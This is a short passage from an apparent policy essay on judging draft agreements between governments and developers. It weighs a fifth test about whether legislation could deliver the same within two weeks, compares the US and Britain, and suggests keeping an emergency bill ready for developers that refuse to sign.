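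A draft fails the fifth test if Congress could provide everything it gives the state within two weeks. With an American developer, the preparations and the speed probably make the agreement worthwhile, as long as the draft passes the other four tests. The case is weaker in Britain, where ministers with a majority can pass a law in a day. Either government should also keep an emergency bill ready for developers that refuse to sign, complete with the panel, the time limit and the rules on compensation.
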